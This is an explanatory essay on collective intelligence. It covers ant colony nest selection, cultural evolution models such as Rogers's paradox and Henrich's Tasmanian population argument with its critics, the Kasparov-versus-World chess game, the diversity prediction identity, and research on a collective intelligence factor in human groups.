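Takao Sasaki, Stephen Pratt and colleagues studied that question in *Temnothorax* ants between 2011 and 2013. A colony of 50 to 200 of these ants can live inside a nutshell. The ants are convenient subjects because researchers can give a lone ant and a whole colony the same choice of nests.

When an ant colony loses its nest, workers spread out to search for a new one. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* explains that each worker inspects a site and, if it passes her own threshold, goes back to lead or carry nestmates there. Some workers have higher thresholds than others. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, the rest of the colony moves in.

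One test uses a decoy, an option that nobody should choose but that can change how the others look. Pratt and Susan Edwards had already tried it on 26 ant colonies, as Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes. Nest A was dark inside, which ants like, but had a large entrance that would be hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was too bright. The colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy that resembled B but was brighter still. B is clearly better than the decoy, while A is better in one respect and worse in another, and this can make B seem more attractive to anyone comparing the three. Honeybees and hummingbirds fall for similar decoys when choosing between sources of nectar, but the ant colonies did not fall for this one.

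That experiment included no lone ants, so it couldn't show that living in a colony was the reason. In 2011, Sasaki and Pratt compared lone ants with colonies and found that decoys changed the preferences of the lone ants but not those of the colonies. Decoys test consistency, though, so a colony that consistently preferred the worse nest would also pass.

In 2012 they offered lone ants and colonies either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose worse when there were eight, while colonies coped much better. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, call the effect on lone ants choice overload.

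Both results make sense if ants in a colony rarely compare nests. A lone ant has to visit several sites and keep track of them, but a colony member typically knows only one and either accepts it or keeps looking. A decoy can't affect her opinion of a nest if she has never seen it, and six extra nests don't burden her memory if other ants inspect them. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) used mathematical analysis and simulations to show that an accept-or-keep-searching rule can account for the colony's choices. Ants can compare nests, so this doesn't prove that they never do.

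Decision times support the same conclusion. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, a lone ant takes longer to choose between two similar nests than between two dissimilar ones, as expected if she is comparing them. Colonies, however, choose faster when the nests are similar. If supporters gather separately at two good nests, the colony can move as soon as either nest has enough.

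For the third test, in 2013, Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues varied how much better one of two nests was. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but lone ants did better when it was large.

A simple calculation shows how a colony can make finer distinctions than its members. Suppose the ants' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and two nests have qualities of 60 and 50. An ant can tell them apart only if her threshold lies between 50 and 60, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise she accepts both or rejects both and has to guess, so overall she is right 55% of the time. If 50 scouts inspect each nest independently, on average 30 accept the better one and 25 the other, and the better nest comes out ahead about 84% of the time. Recruitment can then turn a small lead into a decision, as on the bridge. *Nature of collective decision-making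 by simple yes/no decision units*, a simulation study, gives a similar explanation: with more scouts, it is more likely that some have a threshold that separates the two nests.

The colony in this example passes the average-member test. The experiments applied the same test by comparing colonies with ordinary lone ants, so they don't show that a colony would beat its most discerning scout. The colonies also had greater resources, since a colony can make many more inspections than one ant.

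If the nests have qualities of 90 and 10, a lone ant in the example is right 90% of the time, so the colony has much less to gain. This explains why the colony's advantage would shrink, but not why it would do worse than a lone ant, since the count of acceptances would still favour the better nest almost every time. The disadvantage probably comes from recruitment. A few undemanding scouts may find the poor nest early and bring in enough nestmates to trigger a move before many ants have seen the good one. The colony would then make the same mistake as the ants that stayed on the long branch. If this happened in 15% of moves, the colony would be right at most 85% of the time, while a lone ant that had visited both nests would be right 90% of the time.

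## How much of human ability comes from culture, 1985 to 2024

A honeybee swarm gathers new information for each move within a few days, whereas people inherit most of the information they use. Since the 1980s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have argued that this inheritance, more than individual cleverness, explains why humans can live almost anywhere on land. Their theory treats culture as a second system of inheritance. *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* (Henrich and Tennie) describes this system as evolving alongside genes and interacting with them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello took up the idea by comparing children with apes, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked how population size affects what people can do.

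The theory is about more than social learning, which also occurs in rats, pigeons and octopuses. As Boyd and Richerson (1996) pointed out, most of what animals learn socially is behaviour they can also learn alone. Cumulative culture, which no individual could reproduce from scratch, is rare.

### Why copying alone does not help

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying need not make a population any better off, even though it saves copiers the effort of finding things out. He imagined a species, the "snerdwump", in a world with two possible states, each of which suits one of two behaviours. Some snerdwumps put effort into investigating the world and always find the right behaviour. Others copy a random member of the previous generation without any effort.

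In Rogers's example, everyone starts with a fitness (expected reproductive success) of 1. The right behaviour adds 1 and the wrong one subtracts 1. Investigating always finds the right behaviour but lowers fitness by 0.9, so an investigator ends up with 1.1. Each generation, the environment has an 80% chance of being disturbed, after which its two possible states are equally likely. While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy an investigator. They gain 1 in the 20% of generations without a disturbance. In the rest they are right half the time and gain nothing on average. Their average fitness is therefore 1.2, which is higher than the investigators' 1.1, so copying spreads.

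As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. If a share q of the population copies, a copier gains 0.2(1 − q)/(1 − 0.2q) on average. This falls as q rises, and at q = 0.56 it reaches 0.1, which is also an investigator's net gain. Selection then stops favouring copying. More than half the population now avoids the fitness loss from investigating, but average fitness is 1.1, the same as when nobody copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

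Copiers who are a little more careful escape it. In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed that individuals copy first and investigate only if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose every snerdwump does this and can test a copied behaviour without losing fitness. The whole previous generation had the right behaviour, so copying works 60% of the time: in the 20% of generations without a disturbance, and in half of the other 80%. Snerdwumps investigate only the remaining 40% of the time, and average fitness rises to 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64.

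Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe a similar solution, in which people rely on their own observations when these are clear and copy others when they are not. They add that improvements can accumulate. A small random change to a reasonably good bow helps about half the time, while a large one seldom does, so improving an inherited bow is much easier than designing one. Learners can also choose whom to copy. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his community and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next one. The result could be better than any earlier bow, although nobody has invented anything and the hunter may not know why it works.

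### What explorers could not work out

To show how much foragers have to know, Boyd and colleagues describe winter on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where monthly temperatures average −25 to −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. To get the fat, a hunter sniffed a breathing hole in the ice to check that a seal still used it, laid a bit of down over the opening, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

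In 1846, ice trapped John Franklin's British expedition near King William Island with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Everyone died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

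Franklin's men are an imperfect test of what intelligence can do without local knowledge, because there were more than a hundred of them in a place where Inuit groups were small, and they suffered from scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a smaller party in a place with more food. In 1854, 27 American frontiersmen got lost in the rainforest of Darien in Panama, where monkeys were thriving. The men broke their fishhook and failed to make another, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves, once with a toad. Six died before a British team rescued the others with canoes and guides from the local Cuna people.

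Capable adults evidently can't replace local knowledge in a few months, or even two years. But the Netsilik and the Cuna had centuries, so we can't tell from these stories whether their ancestors gained their knowledge by reasoning or by copying whatever happened to work.

### Toddlers and apes

Tomasello's group proposed that children differ from apes mainly in early skills for learning from other people, and that they use those skills to gain most other human abilities. The rival view is that humans have more general intelligence. If Tomasello's group is right, children too young for school should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects and much better at dealing with people. If humans are more intelligent in general, the children should be better at both.

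In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward, compare amounts, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, understand a hint about where a reward was, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration. The table shows the share of correct responses.

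| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Much of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without those trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still a large difference, as Tomasello's group predicted.

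The chimpanzees and children had equal physical scores overall, but each group did better on some tasks. On the single trial with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees got the reward, compared with 23% of the children. The children were better at using a noise to locate a reward (85% to 61%). Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledged that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

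The comparison also can't separate what children are born with from what they have already learned from other people. Heyes argues in *Culture* (2020) that newborns cannot imitate, and that children develop the ability by interacting with parents and others who are already good at it. If she is right, culture had helped produce the skills that put these children ahead.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

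Even people who are good at copying a skill make mistakes, and Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, calculated how many people must learn from one another to stop those mistakes from eroding the skill.

Suppose *N* people practise a craft such as making nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short. The learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at a distance *a* below the skill of the person they copied, and *a* is larger for crafts that are harder to copy. The curve's spread, *b*, measures how much the learners' results vary.

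The average of a Gumbel distribution with its peak at m is m + 0.577b. The chance that one person's skill is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/b))

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. The chance that all N people are below x is this expression multiplied by itself N times, which gives

exp(−N e^(−(x − m)/b)) = exp(−e^(−(x − m − b ln N)/b))

This is the original formula with m replaced by m + b ln N, so the best of N people is expected to be b ln N above the average.

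If all learners could match the best person, average skill would rise by b ln N in one generation. But their results peak at a below her level, and their average is 0.577b above that peak, so on average they fall short by a − 0.577b. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if N is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). This critical population is about 615 for a/b = 7 and about 1,670 for a/b = 8. The table also shows what happens to four crafts if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800.

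| Difficulty of the craft (a/b) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 227 | +2.9b | +1.3b |
| 7 | about 615 | +1.9b | +0.3b |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9b | −0.7b |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.7b |

When a/b is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person she copied. A population of 615 produces such a learner in roughly 43% of generations, and the gains in those generations just make up for the losses in the others. A larger population does better because its best member is better, if the others can identify her and learn from her. Averaging, which made Condorcet's juries reliable, plays no part.

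In real communities, many children learn from their parents instead. Henrich showed that if only a share p of learning comes from the best person, the skill changes p times as fast but the critical population stays the same. This assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, a population 1/p times as large is still enough, because it contains enough people who copy the best person. With a/b = 7 and p = 0.2, that would be about 3,100 people.

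Henrich and his collaborators later used "collective brain" to mean a connected population that stores, mixes and improves know-how in this way. In the model, N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than the population of a single band or village.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left their descendants some 200 km from the mainland. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

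Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians once had some of these skills and lost them. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Some of the bone tools were probably used to make fitted clothing, which the Tasmanians no longer wore when Europeans met them. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich noted a suggestion that the bones had come from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians had never fished.

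Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, halved it because men and women did different work, and halved it again to exclude children. This leaves 1,000 learners for a typical skill, or 800 without older people, who seldom take up new practices. In the table above, a craft with a/b = 8 improves slowly with 4,000 learners but declines with 800, while easier crafts improve at both sizes. This matches Henrich's reading of the archaeological record, in which fine bone tools disappeared while stone tools became slightly better.

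Henrich argued against the idea that Tasmanians gave up tools because they did not need them. He compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees further south in a similar climate and ate similar animals, but had bows, nets, harpoons, sewn clothing and canoes. The Ona and Yahgan were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with the peoples to their north. A small population can also lose a craft by chance if its few practitioners die. But people could then reinvent it, so chance does not explain why the Tasmanians went without bone tools for more than 3,000 years.

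A sudden loss in Greenland is better documented. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, an isolated group in the northwest. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears). According to Boyd and colleagues, they remembered these tools but could not recreate them. About 40 years later, migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. This is strong evidence that a community can lose a skill it still wants. It is weaker evidence for Henrich's equation, which describes small copying errors that build up over many generations, because the Polar Inuit lost their experts suddenly.

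### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations have very complex technology, as *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports in a review of the debate. The model may still fit these cases, because N includes everyone people can learn from, and a small band may have many neighbours. But this makes the model harder to test, because a small group with elaborate tools counts against it only if someone has measured the group's contacts independently.

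The most thorough criticism came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They objected first to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, at least early in life. In simulations, Vaesen and colleagues found no link between population size and skill when people learned only from a parent or copied the most common behaviour, and they found a link only for some population sizes when people copied at random.

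Henrich's calculation for a mixture of parents and experts partly answers this, since occasionally copying the best can be enough. Field evidence also suggests that people sometimes do so, often after childhood. Krist Vaesen himself had been more favourable four years earlier, when *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) found that Henrich's model largely withstood changes to its assumptions, though a later model by other researchers did not.

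The critics' second objection concerns the word "complex". Henrich's equation is about how hard a skill is to copy, while archaeologists usually count tools or their parts. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, defined complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under Simon's definition.

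The model also leaves out how people respond when a skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90 after an epidemic. Henrich assumes that people switch to something simpler, such as a hand line. They might instead practise more, trade for food, or decide that 90 fish are enough for a smaller community. If extra practice can make up for the loss of gifted teachers, a smaller population need not lose the skill.

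Researchers also disagree about what happened in Tasmania. Universiteit Leiden (2016), where some of the critics worked, said the Tasmanian record conflicts with the population models. The critics accept that simple bone tools disappeared, but argue that Tasmanians later made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich had counted clothing among the losses and described the canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along by swimming. Part of the dispute is therefore about how good these objects were, which the equation cannot settle.

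Henrich and other defenders replied that the critics had ignored research linking population size to language complexity and innovation rates. In November 2016 the critics responded with *Reply to Henrich et al* and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in its subtitle.

Comparisons of many societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even when other factors were included. Collard was also one of the critics who argued in 2016 that the evidence as a whole did not support the theory. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no such relationship. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because better tools can also support larger populations.

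### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can avoid that problem by choosing group size themselves. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net. Players in larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

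In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues ran two experiments in which each learner had either one teacher or five. In the first, people with no experience learned to use an image-editing program and passed on what they knew to the next generation of participants. Over ten generations, learners with five teachers improved, while those with one did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher than with five. By the end of both experiments, every learner with five teachers was better than every learner with one.

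An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that planes flew further over the generations when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not when participants saw two or four. The researchers suspected that seeing several designs had overloaded participants' working memory and made them copy less selectively. Criticizing the study, J. P. Martens suggested that larger groups would have done better if participants had known whom to imitate, for example by reputation. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) called this plausible but said more evidence was needed.

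The results are compatible if access to more people helps only when learners can pick out good examples and absorb them. Henrich's model assumes they can do both. The experiments also involve far fewer people than the societies they represent. A gain from having five teachers instead of one shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it still matters when a population falls from 4,000 to 800.

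### How much is individual reasoning?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they understand causes and effects well enough to invent tools, traps and poisons suited to wherever they live, and to test and refine them within a lifetime. In his view, language and imitation matter because they spread the results of good thinking. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold a similar view and compare the accumulation of knowledge to a ratchet.

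Both sides therefore accept that knowledge accumulates, but they disagree about where the improvements come from. Boyd and colleagues think that many begin as lucky errors or new combinations and spread because people copy whoever succeeds. They also argue that Rogers's paradox undermines the cognitive niche, since easier access to other people's discoveries doesn't by itself make a population better adapted. But the careful snerdwumps escaped the paradox because each could investigate when copying failed, and that solution leaves plenty of room for reasoning.

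People often use techniques without understanding them. Traditional recipes in the Americas mix wood ash into maize meal, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease. Henrich reports that cooks said adding ash was just their custom. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and nursing women from eating the fish most likely to poison them, though the women give quite different reasons for the taboos. Children also copy visibly useless steps in a demonstration, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out. Copying every step wastes effort on a puzzle box, but it is sensible when the learner doesn't know what a step is for, as with the ash in the maize recipes.

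In 2019 Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. Participants moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two designs and their speeds. Over chains of five people the wheels became faster, but participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. In a second condition, people also passed on written theories. These did not improve understanding either, and tended to make the next person focus on one cause and neglect another.

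The experiment shows that understanding is not always necessary. However, the wheel had only four movable weights, and the participants could measure every attempt exactly. People who have to choose among thousands of possible designs, or wait a year to see the result, may depend more on a theory to decide what to try.

The kayak keel came from both reasoning and luck. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, wanted to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate, but were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Others improved the design over the next 50 years. Reimer understood the problem and chose his experiments deliberately, so this was not blind copying,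 but nobody planned the move below the waterline that solved it.

The balance between culture and reasoning can also change as knowledge grows. Henrich points out that early steam engines came before the science of thermodynamics, which engineers then used to improve them. The balance is probably different for Fijian food taboos than for later steam engines.

### What chimpanzees can learn from each other

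If accumulated culture explains much of human ability, it matters why other apes have so little of it. Chimpanzees learn from one another. Henrich and Tennie describe an experiment in which chimpanzees ignored what most of their group did when it earned them nothing extra, but switched when another method brought five times as much food. But they copy much less exactly than humans do. In a study with eight tasks, two-year-olds copied a demonstrated method on their first attempt, whereas apes showed signs of copying only over repeated trials, and only in some tasks.

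Some researchers concluded that apes learn socially only what they could have invented alone. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported evidence against this. They gave two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that released food after a sequence of actions. None of the chimpanzees solved it in three months. The researchers then taught the method to one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned it from these two. Another team reported a similar result for bumblebees that year.

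A chimpanzee might have found the solution given more than three months, and humans supplied the original invention. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that chimpanzees differ from people because they cannot learn what they could not invent themselves. Cumulative culture also requires repeated improvement.

Even improvement over generations does not always take much intelligence. Heyes describes an experiment in which researchers flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over five generations the routes became more direct, while birds that flew alone or with a fixed partner soon stopped improving. But a route home can improve only until it is straight, whereas people can keep changing a bow or a kayak in many ways.

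Henrich's equation suggests one reason chimpanzees have not gone further. If their copying were so poor that a/b was 10 for some useful technique, about 12,400 of them would have to learn from one another to keep improving it, far more than live in any chimpanzee community.

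## Human groups compared with their best members, 1999 to 2021

Knowledge that builds up over generations helps everyone who inherits it, including people who work alone. Whether living people working together can do better than the best of them is a separate question. In June 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone in the world who wanted to vote on the opposing moves.

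### Kasparov against the World

Kasparov played White and moved every two days. The World Team then had a day to vote and played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over four months, though Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the turnout at about 5,000.

Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996, so Microsoft gave this crowd more help. It hired four players aged 14 to 19 as coaches, who each recommended a move, and opened a bulletin board for discussion. According to Marko and Haworth, 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and 10 to 20 people on the board did most of the regular analysis.

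Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach and the US women's champion, connected the two groups. She collected the board's ideas in a growing tree of moves and replies, and used it to argue for her recommendations. Grandmasters stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50, sometimes narrowly. On move 26, when the other three coaches all preferred a different move, hers won by 42.61% to 42.14%. A few dozen people were finding the moves, and the thousands of voters contributed mainly by working out whom to follow.

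After 50 moves, the game was down to seven pieces, and computers later proved that the position was a draw. The World Team lost the draw on move 54, when voters followed Krush, the coach who had usually been right, and pushed a pawn as she and the bulletin board recommended. The other three coaches had proposed two different queen moves, either of which would have held the draw. Four moves later, Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft late, and a weaker move won by 49% to 44%. Her move would also have lost, though many players blamed the delay for the defeat. On 22 October, 51% voted to resign.

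One game can't show that the World Team was stronger than its best member. The right comparison is with how one of the team's grandmasters would have done playing Kasparov alone at the same pace. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 200 points below Kasparov would expect to score 24% against him, for example by drawing about half the games and losing the rest. A strong grandmaster might therefore have come just as close in a single game. Kasparov also had help, since he consulted two other players, used a computer, and read the World Team's public discussion. Still, the contrast with Karpov's easy win suggests that a crowd plays much better when it has a way to find its best analysis and act on it.

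### An identity about averages

Chess moves can't be averaged, but numerical guesses can. In *The Difference* (2007), the social scientist Scott Page popularized an identity that shows exactly how much averaging helps. Let t be the true value, let x₁, x₂ and so on be people's guesses, and let c be the average guess. Then

(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side contains the members' average squared error and the diversity of their guesses, which is the average squared distance of those guesses from c.

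To prove it, write each person's error as (xᵢ − c) + (c − t). Its square is

(xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Averaging this over everyone removes the middle term, because c − t is the same for everyone and the distances xᵢ − c average to zero. The average squared error therefore equals diversity plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting diversity from both sides gives the identity.

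Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. The table shows three sets of guesses.

| Guesses | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 102, 120 | 168 | 152 | 16 | 4 |
| 88, 106, 112 | 108 | 104 | 4 | 36 |
| 90, 102, 150 | 868 | 672 | 196 | 4 |

In the top row, the average guess is 104, so the crowd misses by 4, a squared error of 16. The members miss by 10, 2 and 20, and the squares of those errors, 100, 4 and 400, average 168. The guesses lie 14, 2 and 16 from 104, so diversity is (196 + 4 + 256)/3 = 152. Subtracting diversity from the members' average squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 168 − 152 = 16.

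Diversity can't be negative, so by this measure a crowd is never worse than its average member, and it is better whenever its members disagree. This holds for any set of guesses, even if people copy each other or know nothing about sweets, so beating the average member isn't evidence that a crowd's members are wise. Correlated errors limit the gain because guesses that miss in the same direction by similar amounts have little diversity.

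The identity does not guarantee that the crowd will beat its best member, which happens only in the middle row. If every guess is too high, the lowest is the best, and the average can't be lower than that. A crowd can therefore beat its best member only if some guesses are too high and others too low.

A more diverse crowd can also be less accurate. In the bottom row, Carla guesses 150 instead of 120. Diversity is more than four times as great as in the top row, but the members' average squared error is higher by a larger amount, so the crowd does worse.

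### Can a diverse group beat a group of the ablest?

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated agents that searched for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three jumps of between 1 and 12 steps, such as 2, 5 and 9. From point 50, an agent with those jumps would check points 52, 55 and 59 and move if it found a higher value. It stopped when none of its jumps led to a higher value.

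Hong and Page ranked all the possible agents by how well they did alone. They then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Within each team, one agent searched until it was stuck and another continued from there, stopping only when no agent could improve the result. The random team scored about two points higher on the 100-point scale.

The best agents tended to have similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random team has more ways to continue. Each of the 12 possible jumps has a 75% chance of being missing from a given agent, but only a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% chance of being missing from all ten, so the team has about 11.3 of the 12 jumps on average.

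Hong and Page also proved that, given a large enough pool of agents, a large enough group drawn at random from it will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that no agent ever makes a solution worse, and that for every solution short of the best, some agent can change it.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, arguing that the theorem was trivial once stripped of its notation because it compares a group that has every available method with a group that has only one. The agents come from a limited set of types, so a very large pool contains many copies of the best type, and the group of the best agents consists entirely of those copies. Ten copies of one agent get stuck where a single copy does. The random group is large enough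 to include every type, so someone in it can always make progress.

Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem. Suppose two solutions are equally good and neither is the best. If one agent always changes the first into the second and another always changes it back, the group meets all the theorem's assumptions but never reaches the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. She also objected that the random team in the simulation might have succeeded because of randomness, which often helps computer searches, and not because of diversity.

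The philosopher Daniel Singer answered the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that the random teams did well because their members had different jumps, and that a team chosen for variety has the same advantage. This seems right, since a team in Hong and Page's model gets stuck only where none of its jumps helps, regardless of how the team was chosen.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem is harder to answer. A theorem can be easy to prove and still useful, but this one doesn't show how often real groups of experts are as alike as copies. In the simulation, each point's value was also unrelated to its neighbours', so doing well on one circle gave an agent no advantage on another. Real expertise usually does carry over from one problem to the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019)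 made the values vary more smoothly and found that groups of the best agents could then win.

Hong and Page also assumed that all agents agree on which of two solutions is better. An agent with an unusual method therefore only has to find an improvement, and the others will accept it at once. On the World Team, three coaches had moves that would have saved the draw, but they had to persuade the voters.

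### A general factor of group ability

Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor general intelligence, or g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor, which they called c.

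Researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

In the first study, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for 18%. The figures in the second study were 44% and 20%. Psychologists find similar results for individuals, where the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50%.

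However, the main factor can account for 43% of the variation even when the tasks are only weakly related. If five tasks are uncorrelated, any one factor accounts for about 20%. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of r, the main factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5, which is 42% when r is 0.28. At that correlation, groups' scores on one task account for only 8% of the variation in their scores on another.

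A group's c score predicted its result at checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the most intelligent member's score. The table shows what was associated with a high c when Woolley and colleagues combined the two studies.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
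| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Variation in how often members spoke | −0.41 |

The researchers measured social sensitivity with a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it than men, which explained most of the link between c and the share of women. Some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and c was lower in groups where a few people dominated the conversation.

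Both correlations with members' intelligence were weak but statistically significant in the combined data, though people often retell this study as if members' intelligence did not matter. With fewer than 200 groups, it is hard to be confident that 0.26 is really higher than 0.15. Because c ranks groups only against one another, the group with the highest score could still do worse than its best member.

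Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the evidence for a general factor, c, was weak. Many tasks were only weakly related to it. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, c correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral judgments and 0.38 with brainstorming.

Credé and Howardson also suggested that differences in effort could make unrelated tasks look related. Suppose that one group in ten does not try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Even if the tasks had nothing else in common, any two would then correlate at about 0.26, close to the 0.28 in the first study. This example shows that the effect could be serious, but not that it occurred. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the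 data did not support this explanation and that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the correlations with individual tasks.

In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to replicate the original results in three studies with 312 people. They found a general factor that accounted for 40 to 50% of the variation. But the members' intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups in this factor, whereas a correlation of 0.15, as in the 2010 paper, would explain only about 2%. Having more women did not raise a group's score.

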